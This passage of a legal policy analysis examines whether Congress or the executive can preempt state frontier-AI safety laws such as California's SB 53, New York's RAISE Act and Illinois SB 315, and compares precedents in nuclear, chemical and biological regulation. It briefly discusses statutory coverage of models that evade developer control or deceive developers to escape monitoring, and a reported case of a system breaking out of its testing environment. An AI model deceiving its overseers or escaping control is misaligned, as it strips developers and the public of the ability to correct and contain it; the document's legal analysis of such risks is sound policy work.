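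*Ross* leaves little room for a Commerce Clause challenge to the publication rule. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and many of those it burdens are Californian. A company can write one plan and publish it once. The benefits are hard to measure, but the cost of writing and posting a document is small for a company that spends billions on training. A state rule that blocked a model's release or forced a company to retrain it would impose a heavier burden. Frazier's point that developers cannot make a separate model for each state would be stronger against such a rule, though the pork producers in *Ross* made a similar argument and lost.

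In the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development on the grounds that such development is an "inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". *Just Security* replies that these are reasons why Congress can regulate, "not reasons why states cannot". The cases support that reply. The main exception is *Zschernig*, which concerned a state that was passing judgment on foreign governments.

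A developer would probably do better with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI has used it to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in the Ninth Circuit in the spring. A win for xAI could also endanger SB 53's publication duty. But the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so it is no reason to prefer a federal disclosure law to a state one.

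### Why Congress cannot simply order states to stop

Congress could displace the publication rule by statute, but the statute would have to regulate people or companies, because the Constitution does not let Congress command the states to govern as it wishes. A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to legalize it, and in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress had unconstitutionally given an order to state legislatures. Earlier cases had applied this anti-commandeering rule when Congress told states to pass a law or told their officials to run a federal programme, and *Murphy* applied it to an order not to pass a law.

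Many ordinary preemption clauses also begin with words like "no state may". The Court dealt with this by looking at what a clause does for private parties. The 1978 airline statute is valid because it gives airlines a federal right to choose their fares and routes, subject only to federal rules. A preemption clause therefore has to meet two conditions:

- it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress
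- courts must be able to read it as a regulation of private actors.

The FRONTIER Act should satisfy both requirements. The commerce power covers companies that sell AI models across the country, and the bill imposes federal duties on developers while exempting them from further state duties on the same subjects. The bill also respects the anti-commandeering rule because it lets state attorneys general choose whether to take part. Ordering them to do so would violate the rule.

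The constitutional basis for the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 was less certain. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that it would have blocked state law whether or not that law conflicted with any federal rule, and that this invited scrutiny under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. A defender could answer that the moratorium would have given AI companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules, as the 1978 statute did for airlines. But airlines remained subject to federal regulation, while the moratorium would not have replaced state AI rules with federal ones. The Senate removed the provision, so no court had to decide the question.

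### Executive Order 14365

Without a statute from Congress, the administration has tried to restrain the states through the executive branch. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order objects that states create 50 different regulatory regimes, force "ideological bias" into models, and regulate beyond their borders. It presents AI as a race with adversaries but does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination. A draft leaked in November had also criticized SB 53 and its "catastrophic risk" standard, according to the National Law Review's *White House Draft EO Targets State AI Laws as New EO Emphasizes* (2025).

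The order itself does not displace any state law. It gives agencies tasks, most of which have run late. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) found that only the Justice Department met its deadline.

| Task in the order | Deadline | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 30 days | Set up on 9 January 2026, merged into a wider task force in the autumn |
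| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late June |
| Notice denying some broadband money to states with such laws | 11 March 2026 | Rules for that money still missing on 30 September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in late June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final in late November |

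The FCC proceeding matters most for the publication rule, because the order calls for the commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission's powers come from statutes about communications, and an AI model is not obviously a communications service. PYMNTS (2025) reports that more than 20 state attorneys general from both parties told the commission in an existing proceeding that it had no statutory authority to preempt state AI laws.

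The AI Litigation Task Force's "sole responsibility" was at first to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Attorney General Todd Blanche has since given the task force's work to a new Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's term for AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the new body focuses on crime and on misuse of AI by foreign governments and others, but also coordinates the civil suits the department brings. It has taken over the old task force's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, so it can still sue states, though this is now one of many jobs.

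### The suits over Colorado's AI Act

The task force's main court case so far has been in Colorado. The state's 2024 act, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating when companies use them for decisions such as hiring. On 9 April 2026, xAI challenged the act in federal court in Denver. According to Jenner & Block's summary of the complaint, xAI claimed that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection of the law.

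The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news outlet, reports that the department used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that gives it a right to intervene in equal protection cases. The department's complaint relied on equal protection alone. *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026) quotes the department's lawyers, who claim that the Colorado act "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate".

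Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request for a stay. The stay temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the act, but the judge was approving an agreement between the parties and did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Jung counts the stay as the task force's first win. Colorado then rewrote the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. HR Dive (2026) reports that the judge's order allowed xAI to renew its challenge within 28 days of Colorado's adopting a new law or implementing rules. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, listed the case as ongoing on 1 June. In late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

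The Colorado case is therefore weak evidence about whether a weapons-risk law would survive, because the department did not argue that security belongs to the federal government. Its equal protection argument does not apply to a duty to publish a weapons plan, and without an equal protection claim it could not use the same provision to join a suit against SB 53. The department could try to bring its own case, but Jung expects it to have more difficulty suing without a private company. He also notes that lawsuits challenge one law at a time and that plaintiffs must prove each law unconstitutional.

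### The FTC's theory and EPIC's objection

The FTC's proposed policy statement would go further than a lawsuit because its reasoning could apply to many state laws at once. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

1. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers.
2. A company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal deceives them, and so violates Section 5.
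3. If a state law requires such steering, the company cannot obey both that law and Section 5.
4. Federal law therefore displaces the state law to the extent of the conflict.

The third step is doubtful even by the commission's account. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by telling users truthfully what its model is meant to do. If so, the company can comply with both the state law and Section 5 by disclosing that it follows the state law. The commission would have to show that no adequate disclosure was possible.

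The theory fits the publication rule even less well, because publishing a plan does not change a model's answers. A state rule that made models refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen would change their answers, but the commission seems unlikely to object. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reports that the proposed statement raises no issue with blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

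The fullest argument against preemption by the executive is in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which has passed no law preempting state AI legislation and has repeatedly rejected proposals to do so. EPIC argues that the White House therefore cannot preempt state AI laws through an executive order or an agency. It adds that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that a company that ignored such a law would be more likely to violate Section 5.

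The administration responds that it is enforcing existing federal law. In its view, the FTC Act, a statute, preempts state law, and the commission only explains how. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) says that Colorado's act appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. The same defence covers the task force, which has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal rule. The executive order goes further by calling for action against "onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress sets a national standard, because an onerous law can still be valid.

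EPIC's claim is too broad in one respect, because an agency can displace state law through a binding regulation if Congress has given it the power to issue one. But the FTC has proposed a policy statement, which lacks the force of law. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) points out that the commission itself acknowledges that the FTC Act has no applicable express preemption clause. Even NetChoice, a technology trade group that wants national rules, concedes in its *Comments for the Record on the Federal Trade Commission Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that non-binding guidance is no substitute for preemption.

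*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) suggests that a court would not defer to such a statement. A Vermont musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer for failing to warn of the danger. The Food and Drug Administration had declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a drug's label preempted suits like hers. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that declaration and upheld her award. EPIC therefore has the stronger argument about legal power. The proposed statement could still make companies fear an FTC investigation if they follow state law, and EPIC says the statement is intended to do that.

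### Broadband money

The federal government can also pay states to give up a law, without preempting it. About $21 billion remains from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The order tells the Commerce Department to withhold "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks, from states with onerous AI laws. It also tells agencies to consider whether other grants could require a state not to enforce such a law while it receives the money.

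The sums are large for some states. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that New Hampshire has nearly $200 million at stake and that six senators from both parties have pressed the department to issue its overdue rules. States do not yet know which AI laws would cost them money.

Congress may attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the conditions must be clear and related to the grant's purpose. The 2021 broadband law does not mention state AI rules, so a state could argue that the Commerce Department had invented the condition. It could also argue that a laboratory's plan for weapons risks is unrelated to rural internet access. The order seems written to meet this second objection, because it directs the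 department to describe how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects.

A similar dispute has already reached California. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) describes a broadband grant condition that would keep the state from enforcing certain laws on internet prices and net neutrality against companies that receive the money. Consumer groups have asked Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse $1.42 billion unless the federal government removes the condition. A similar condition on AI could keep California from enforcing SB 53 for as long as the grant lasted, even if no court found the law unconstitutional.

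## What do state laws already require on these risks?

SB 53, the law that such a grant condition could suspend, already covers much of what a national security carve-out would make federal. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, includes the legislature's finding that carelessly developed AI could pose catastrophic risks, including "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", which are the three subjects of the proposed federal domain.

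California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with text close to that of California's law.

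The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, came third. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the state senate and 110–0 in the house, with co-sponsors from both parties. The Daily Herald reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

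Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers will operate their models in these states as well as everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits the definitions and core duties better, because these are nearly word for word the same in all three laws, but "patchwork" fits the deadlines, audits and paperwork.

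### What companies must do

Each law applies to frontier developers and uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the FRONTIER Act. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including:

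- the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, and what it does when a model crosses one
- how it decides whether to release a model
- how it uses outside experts to check its assessments
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

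Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report mainly lists the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years.

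None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets an official block a release because a model is dangerous. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds. The amended RAISE Act omits the earlier New York bill's ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk.

The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
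| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
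| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency's power to write rules | To recognize federal standards | General | None stated |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the statutes set no penalty for failing to do so.

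Registration in New York and Illinois comes closest to a licence, although a company can register no matter how dangerous its model is. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state until it has paid its share of the regulator's costs and filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The Illinois audit requirement goes further than anything in the other two laws. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

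California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report a substantial danger to the public, even if their employer has broken no law. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

### How the states define catastrophic risk

The content of a safety framework depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which all three states define in the same way. A risk has to meet four conditions:

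1. It is foreseeable and material, and arises from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
2. The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model would help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evade control.

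The first condition covers unreleased models, because storage and internal use both count. The word "contribute" in the second means the model need not be the main cause. Property can be intangible, so the loss of valuable data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up slowly. If criminals used a model for 2,000 unconnected frauds costing $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A self-spreading program that did the same damage over a weekend would probably count as one incident.

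The fourth condition matters most for the boundary between state and federal law, because it lists the kinds of conduct that states already cover. Its weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so advice on spreading a pathogen counts as well as advice on making one. The model need not act on its own for the clause to apply. The clause does not cover conventional explosives.

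The crime clause covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording avoids the question of whether a machine can have criminal intent. The clause would cover an AI agent that took a billion dollars from bank accounts on its own.

The control clause covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It does not require a weapon or a crime, so it could apply to an escaped model that caused a deadly industrial accident. The laws do not define "control".

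The definition has three exclusions. The first excludes information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is simple to apply if a model repeats a textbook, but much harder if it combines facts from many papers into a working procedure. The second excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer need not plan for harm from a lawful military operation. The third excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. It adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

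### Does a cyberattack directed by a person count?

The crime clause applies only to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Grammatically, that phrase applies to cyberattacks as well as the listed crimes. The law firm O'Melveny reads the clause this way and calls the covered risks a "narrow set".

A gang might use a model to find a flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it, with gang members choosing the target and checking each step. If 60 patients died, the harm would pass the casualty threshold, but the crime clause would not apply because humans supervised the attack throughout. The weapons clause would not apply either, because it leaves out cyber weapons. A prosecutor might argue that the gang had tricked the model into evading its developer's control, but in ordinary language the gang evaded that control and the model followed its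 instructions.

The answer is less certain if the gang types one instruction and leaves an AI agent to work alone for a week. Oversight, intervention and supervision happen while work is under way, so the initial instruction alone probably does not take the attack outside the definition, although the statute does not settle the point.

A state could argue for a broader reading. The California findings mention AI-enabled hacking without requiring autonomy, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. Both points could help a judge decide what counts as "meaningful" oversight, but they would hardly justify ignoring the condition.

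State law covers AI-assisted weapons and escaped models much more fully than cyberattacks. A developer can leave human-directed hacking out of its California framework without breaking the law, even though criminals and foreign governments are likely to direct many AI-assisted attacks themselves.

### Which incidents companies must report

The laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
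- harm results from a catastrophic risk
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The first and third require only one injured person, so some reportable incidents are much smaller than a catastrophe. But because of the injury requirement, if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws, even though such theft is one of the main reasons for calling AI a national security matter.

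The same problem arises with the escape Rep. Houchin described in July, in which a system broke out of its testing environment. If no injury or catastrophic harm resulted, a developer would have to report such an escape only if the model had used deception against the developer. The laws also exempt deception during a test designed to provoke it. A test of hacking skill is not clearly such a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the exemption applied.

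Incident information reported under state law can still reach the federal government. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require disclosure within 24 hours to an appropriate authority. This can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which could include the FBI. The states may also pass incident reports on to federal agencies.

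### When federal compliance satisfies state law

Each law also lets a company meet some or all of its state duties by following a federal standard, even if Congress never preempts state law. California's procedure for this has four steps.

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's.
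2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. As long as it does so, it counts as complying with California's rules on incident reporting, even if the federal standard sends no reports to California.
4. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.

New York's clause works the same way, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it. In both states the clause covers only incident reporting, so a company that follows a federal standard still has to publish a safety framework under state law.

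The Illinois clause is broader because compliance with a federal standard can replace the whole state act, but it is harder to satisfy because that standard must also require equivalent independent audits and address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer satisfy a duty to produce a safety protocol by accepting certain European Union requirements or reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

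The clauses accept guidance documents, so a federal standard could qualify without being binding. The June order's voluntary testing framework is still a poor candidate. It concerns testing before release, and states cannot easily compare their own rules with it because the White House has not published it.

These clauses address part of the industry's complaint about duplicate rules. If Congress adopted strong reporting rules, a developer could follow one standard in all three states. But state officials would decide whether the federal rules were strong enough, and could withdraw their approval if Congress or an agency weakened those rules, so the clauses don't guarantee companies a permanent national rule.

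California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both legislatures decided that the subject needed a single set of rules statewide, and supporters of federal preemption make the same argument for the whole country.

### Enforcement and thin frameworks

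The enforcement record is short. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. California's incident reports are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized summaries of them in 2027, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. For now, the public can read companies' frameworks, but no official figures are public on how many incidents companies have reported.

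Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports that prediction because it requires no audit and gives no agency the power to inspect a laboratory. The group's later objection to federal preemption is consistent with this criticism, since if SB 53 is too weak to be the national standard, states have a reason to go beyond it.

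A more basic problem is that a company can comply with SB 53 with a framework that gives little detail. The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum quality for the description. Bullock gives xAI's bare-bones framework as an example, and he sees no realistic way under SB 53 to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors.

The penalties may encourage companies to make vague commitments. A company can be fined for skipping a specific test it promised to run before every release, but it could hardly violate a promise only to "consider appropriate testing." The maximum fine, $1 million, is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large.

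New York's law is somewhat stronger. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, and the new office can write rules explaining what this means. Bullock's doubts about New York's capacity apply less to such rules, because listing the information a framework must contain takes much less expertise than judging whether a model is safe.

Auditors in Illinois will mainly check whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own framework. They must also assess internal controls and can recommend improvements. A company could still pass by following a framework that commits it to very little.

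### White House pressure on Tennessee and Utah

Republican legislators have also tried to pass frontier safety laws, and the White House has opposed them directly. In Tennessee, State Senator Ken Yager proposed SB 2171, which combined rules for frontier developers with protections for children who use chatbots. According to NetChoice, which opposed the bill, the frontier rules would require public safety plans, risk disclosures before release and quarterly reports to the state attorney general. NetChoice also warned that the Justice Department might sue Tennessee, and that the child safety exception in Trump's December 2025 order would not protect the duties on catastrophic risk.

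On 7 April 2026, Yager told a committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reports that he described the amended bill as covering "only chatbots". Two weeks earlier he had promoted the full version to another committee, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

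The news site StateScoop reports that the narrower text still used the term "frontier developers" but applied to companies whose chatbots earned at least $25 million a year and were likely to attract minors. BillTrack50 lists Tennessee's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (2026) as dead on 24 April.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House called Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah "unfixable". The bill failed, but bills also fail for local reasons, so the White House's opposition does not by itself explain the outcome. MultiState reports that frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure in Utah, Nebraska and Florida, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband money. The evidence that pressure changed the outcome is strongest in Tennessee, where the sponsor himself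 explained the amendment.

The pressure did not stop Illinois, whose house passed SB 315 unanimously seven weeks after Yager's announcement. But in Tennessee, White House pressure by telephone had roughly the effect that a statutory national security carve-out would have. The state could consider rules on children's chatbots, but the provisions on catastrophic risk were dropped, and no federal duty replaced them. Tennesseans can still read the safety frameworks that California requires, because companies have to publish them online.

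## How federal is the risk of chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons?

Commentators assign this AI risk to the federal government more readily than any other. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who would leave most uses of AI to the states, list the spread of chemical and biological weapons among the areas that most clearly need federal expertise. But governments regulated the ingredients of these weapons long before AI could help anyone use them, and Congress has rarely barred the states from doing so. It has divided authority between the federal and state governments differently for each hazard, and only nuclear regulation is close to exclusively federal.

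### Nuclear and radiological material

Nuclear energy in the United States began as a federal monopoly. In 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors under federal licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licences and, as Fu and Phillips-Robins note, keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility.

Federal law controls information about nuclear weapons even more tightly. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. This information is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government document. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after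 another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine is valid. An AI model that derived a weapon design from public physics would raise the same question. Only the federal government can decide which designs are secret and who may read them.

Outside that core, states do much of the regulating. A 1959 amendment lets the NRC agree to hand a state its authority over some radioactive materials if the state's programme is adequate and compatible with the federal one. About 40 states have such agreements. Their agencies license the radioactive sources that hospitals, factories and universities use, including some that a terrorist could put in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive. The NRC keeps control of reactors, exports and amounts of nuclear fuel large enough to sustain a chain reaction, and it can take back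 the authority it has handed over.

States also decide whether they want nuclear power at all. In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until a federal agency had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Two utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act overrode this moratorium, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983). The Court held that the federal government has complete control of nuclear safety, while states keep their authority over the need for power, its cost and the use of land. A moratorium based on fear of radiation would have been invalid, but the Court accepted California's explanation that its concern was economic, because reactors might have to shut down if their storage pools filled up.

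The Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) also left lawsuits for damages to the states. Over three days in 1974, monitors at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma detected contamination on Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst, and it had also spread through her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident that month, and her father sued the company under Oklahoma law. The NRC's report found one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples, although evidence at trial pointed to other lapses. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages.

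An appeals court threw out the punitive award, reasoning that punishing a company for unsafe practices intrudes on federal control as much as a state safety statute would. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. The majority found that Congress knew the NRC had exclusive authority over nuclear safety but still assumed that people injured by radiation could use state remedies. The majority accepted some tension between that federal authority and those remedies. If Congress gave a federal agency sole control of AI weapons safety, *Silkwood* would help victims argue that they could still sue a developer under state law, unless the statute barred such suits.

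State whistleblower protections could survive on similar grounds. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a technician at a nuclear facility claimed her employer had retaliated against her for reporting safety violations. The U.S. Supreme Court let her sue for emotional distress under state law because such a claim had no direct and substantial effect on decisions about nuclear safety.

In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court focused on why California had acted, an approach that became harder to defend after *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia bans uranium mining, and a mining company claimed that the state's real motive was fear of radiation. Six justices ruled for Virginia but split evenly on the reasoning. Justice Gorsuch's group wrote that preemption should generally depend on what a state did, since inquiries into legislators' hidden motives are unreliable. Justice Ginsburg's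 group thought it enough that the Atomic Energy Act leaves mining on private land unregulated. Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted*, concludes that the role of a state's purpose is still unsettled.

If Congress preempted state AI laws "aimed at national security risks", a state could defend a weapons disclosure rule as consumer protection, and judges would have to decide whether that was its real purpose. Congress could avoid this problem by listing the duties that states may not impose.

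Nuclear law is the best precedent for reserving an area of AI regulation to the federal government, but under it a federal regulator licenses and inspects every reactor. Bullock argues from this history that Congress should preempt only as much state law as its own policies replace. On that view, a federal AI law that mainly required companies to publish documents would justify preempting state publication rules and little else.

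### Chemicals

Congress made federal security standards for chemical plants a minimum that states could exceed. Under a programme it created in 2006, companies that held more than set amounts of about 300 chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department identified the plants that terrorists were most likely to attack or steal from, and those plants had to adopt security plans that met federal standards. After the department suggested in its first rules that they might override state law, Congress provided in 2007 that states could adopt stricter rules unless there was an "actual conflict" with the federal programme. This protected New Jersey, which had many chemical plants and its own security requirements.

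The programme's authority lapsed on 28 July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. Federal officials could no longer enforce security plans at more than 3,000 high-risk plants or check people with access to them against a terrorist watchlist. State rules did not depend on the federal statute, so they stayed in force. If Congress had imposed a ceiling, states could have legislated again once it expired, but they would have had to rebuild their programmes from nothing. This is a practical reason to make a federal AI statute a floor, since Congress could also let that statute lapse or fail to fund the agency that enforces it.

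The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of federal chemical weapons law in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, wanted revenge on a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend burned her thumb once and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the international Chemical Weapons Convention.

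The Court held that the statute did not cover her crime. Judges presume that Congress leaves ordinary local crime to the states unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and nobody would call what Bond did chemical warfare in ordinary English. The Court added that the Convention lets each country choose whether national or local authorities enforce it, so even a treaty on weapons of mass destruction does not require exclusive federal control.

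*Bond* limits how courts read vague statutes more than it limits Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the Court based its ruling on what Congress had intended and did not consider whether the commerce power could support the prosecution. Three justices would have held that the treaty power could not support it. A clearly worded AI statute based on interstate commerce could therefore cover even small poisonings, though the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 casualties would exclude them.

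The case also shows the risk of relying on one level of government. Local police took no action after the friend's repeated calls and eventually told her to phone the post office. Federal postal inspectors then caught Bond on camera.

### Pathogens and synthetic DNA

Federal control is stricter for dangerous pathogens. A laboratory must register with the Select Agent Program to keep any of roughly 60 listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Congress created much of this system in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people. A separate federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon.

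Even so, states and cities regulate laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research in 1977, and laboratories there need a city permit to do such work. States also have the main responsibility for public health. Doctors report suspected plague or smallpox to state or local health departments, which can order people into quarantine. The first victims of a biological attack might seem to have an ordinary infection, so these departments could be the first to notice the attack.

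Federal rules on synthetic DNA are much weaker. Someone with enough skill can assemble certain viruses from DNA fragments ordered from commercial suppliers. Careful suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024 the Biden administration published a screening framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that did this. Privately funded buyers could still use suppliers that did not. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. California's legislature considered a screening requirement in 2021, but the bill, AB 70, did not become law.

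Screening needs a national rule because a customer refused by one supplier can order from another in a different state. A federal minimum would be enough, and states could still require stricter screening of orders sent to their residents.

### Explosives

Among CBRNE weapons, the case for exclusive federal control is weakest for conventional explosives. Manufacturers, importers and dealers need a licence from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and buyers generally need a federal permit. States and cities also license people who carry out blasting and set their own storage rules. Applicants for a federal licence must certify that they are familiar with the state and local laws where the business will operate.

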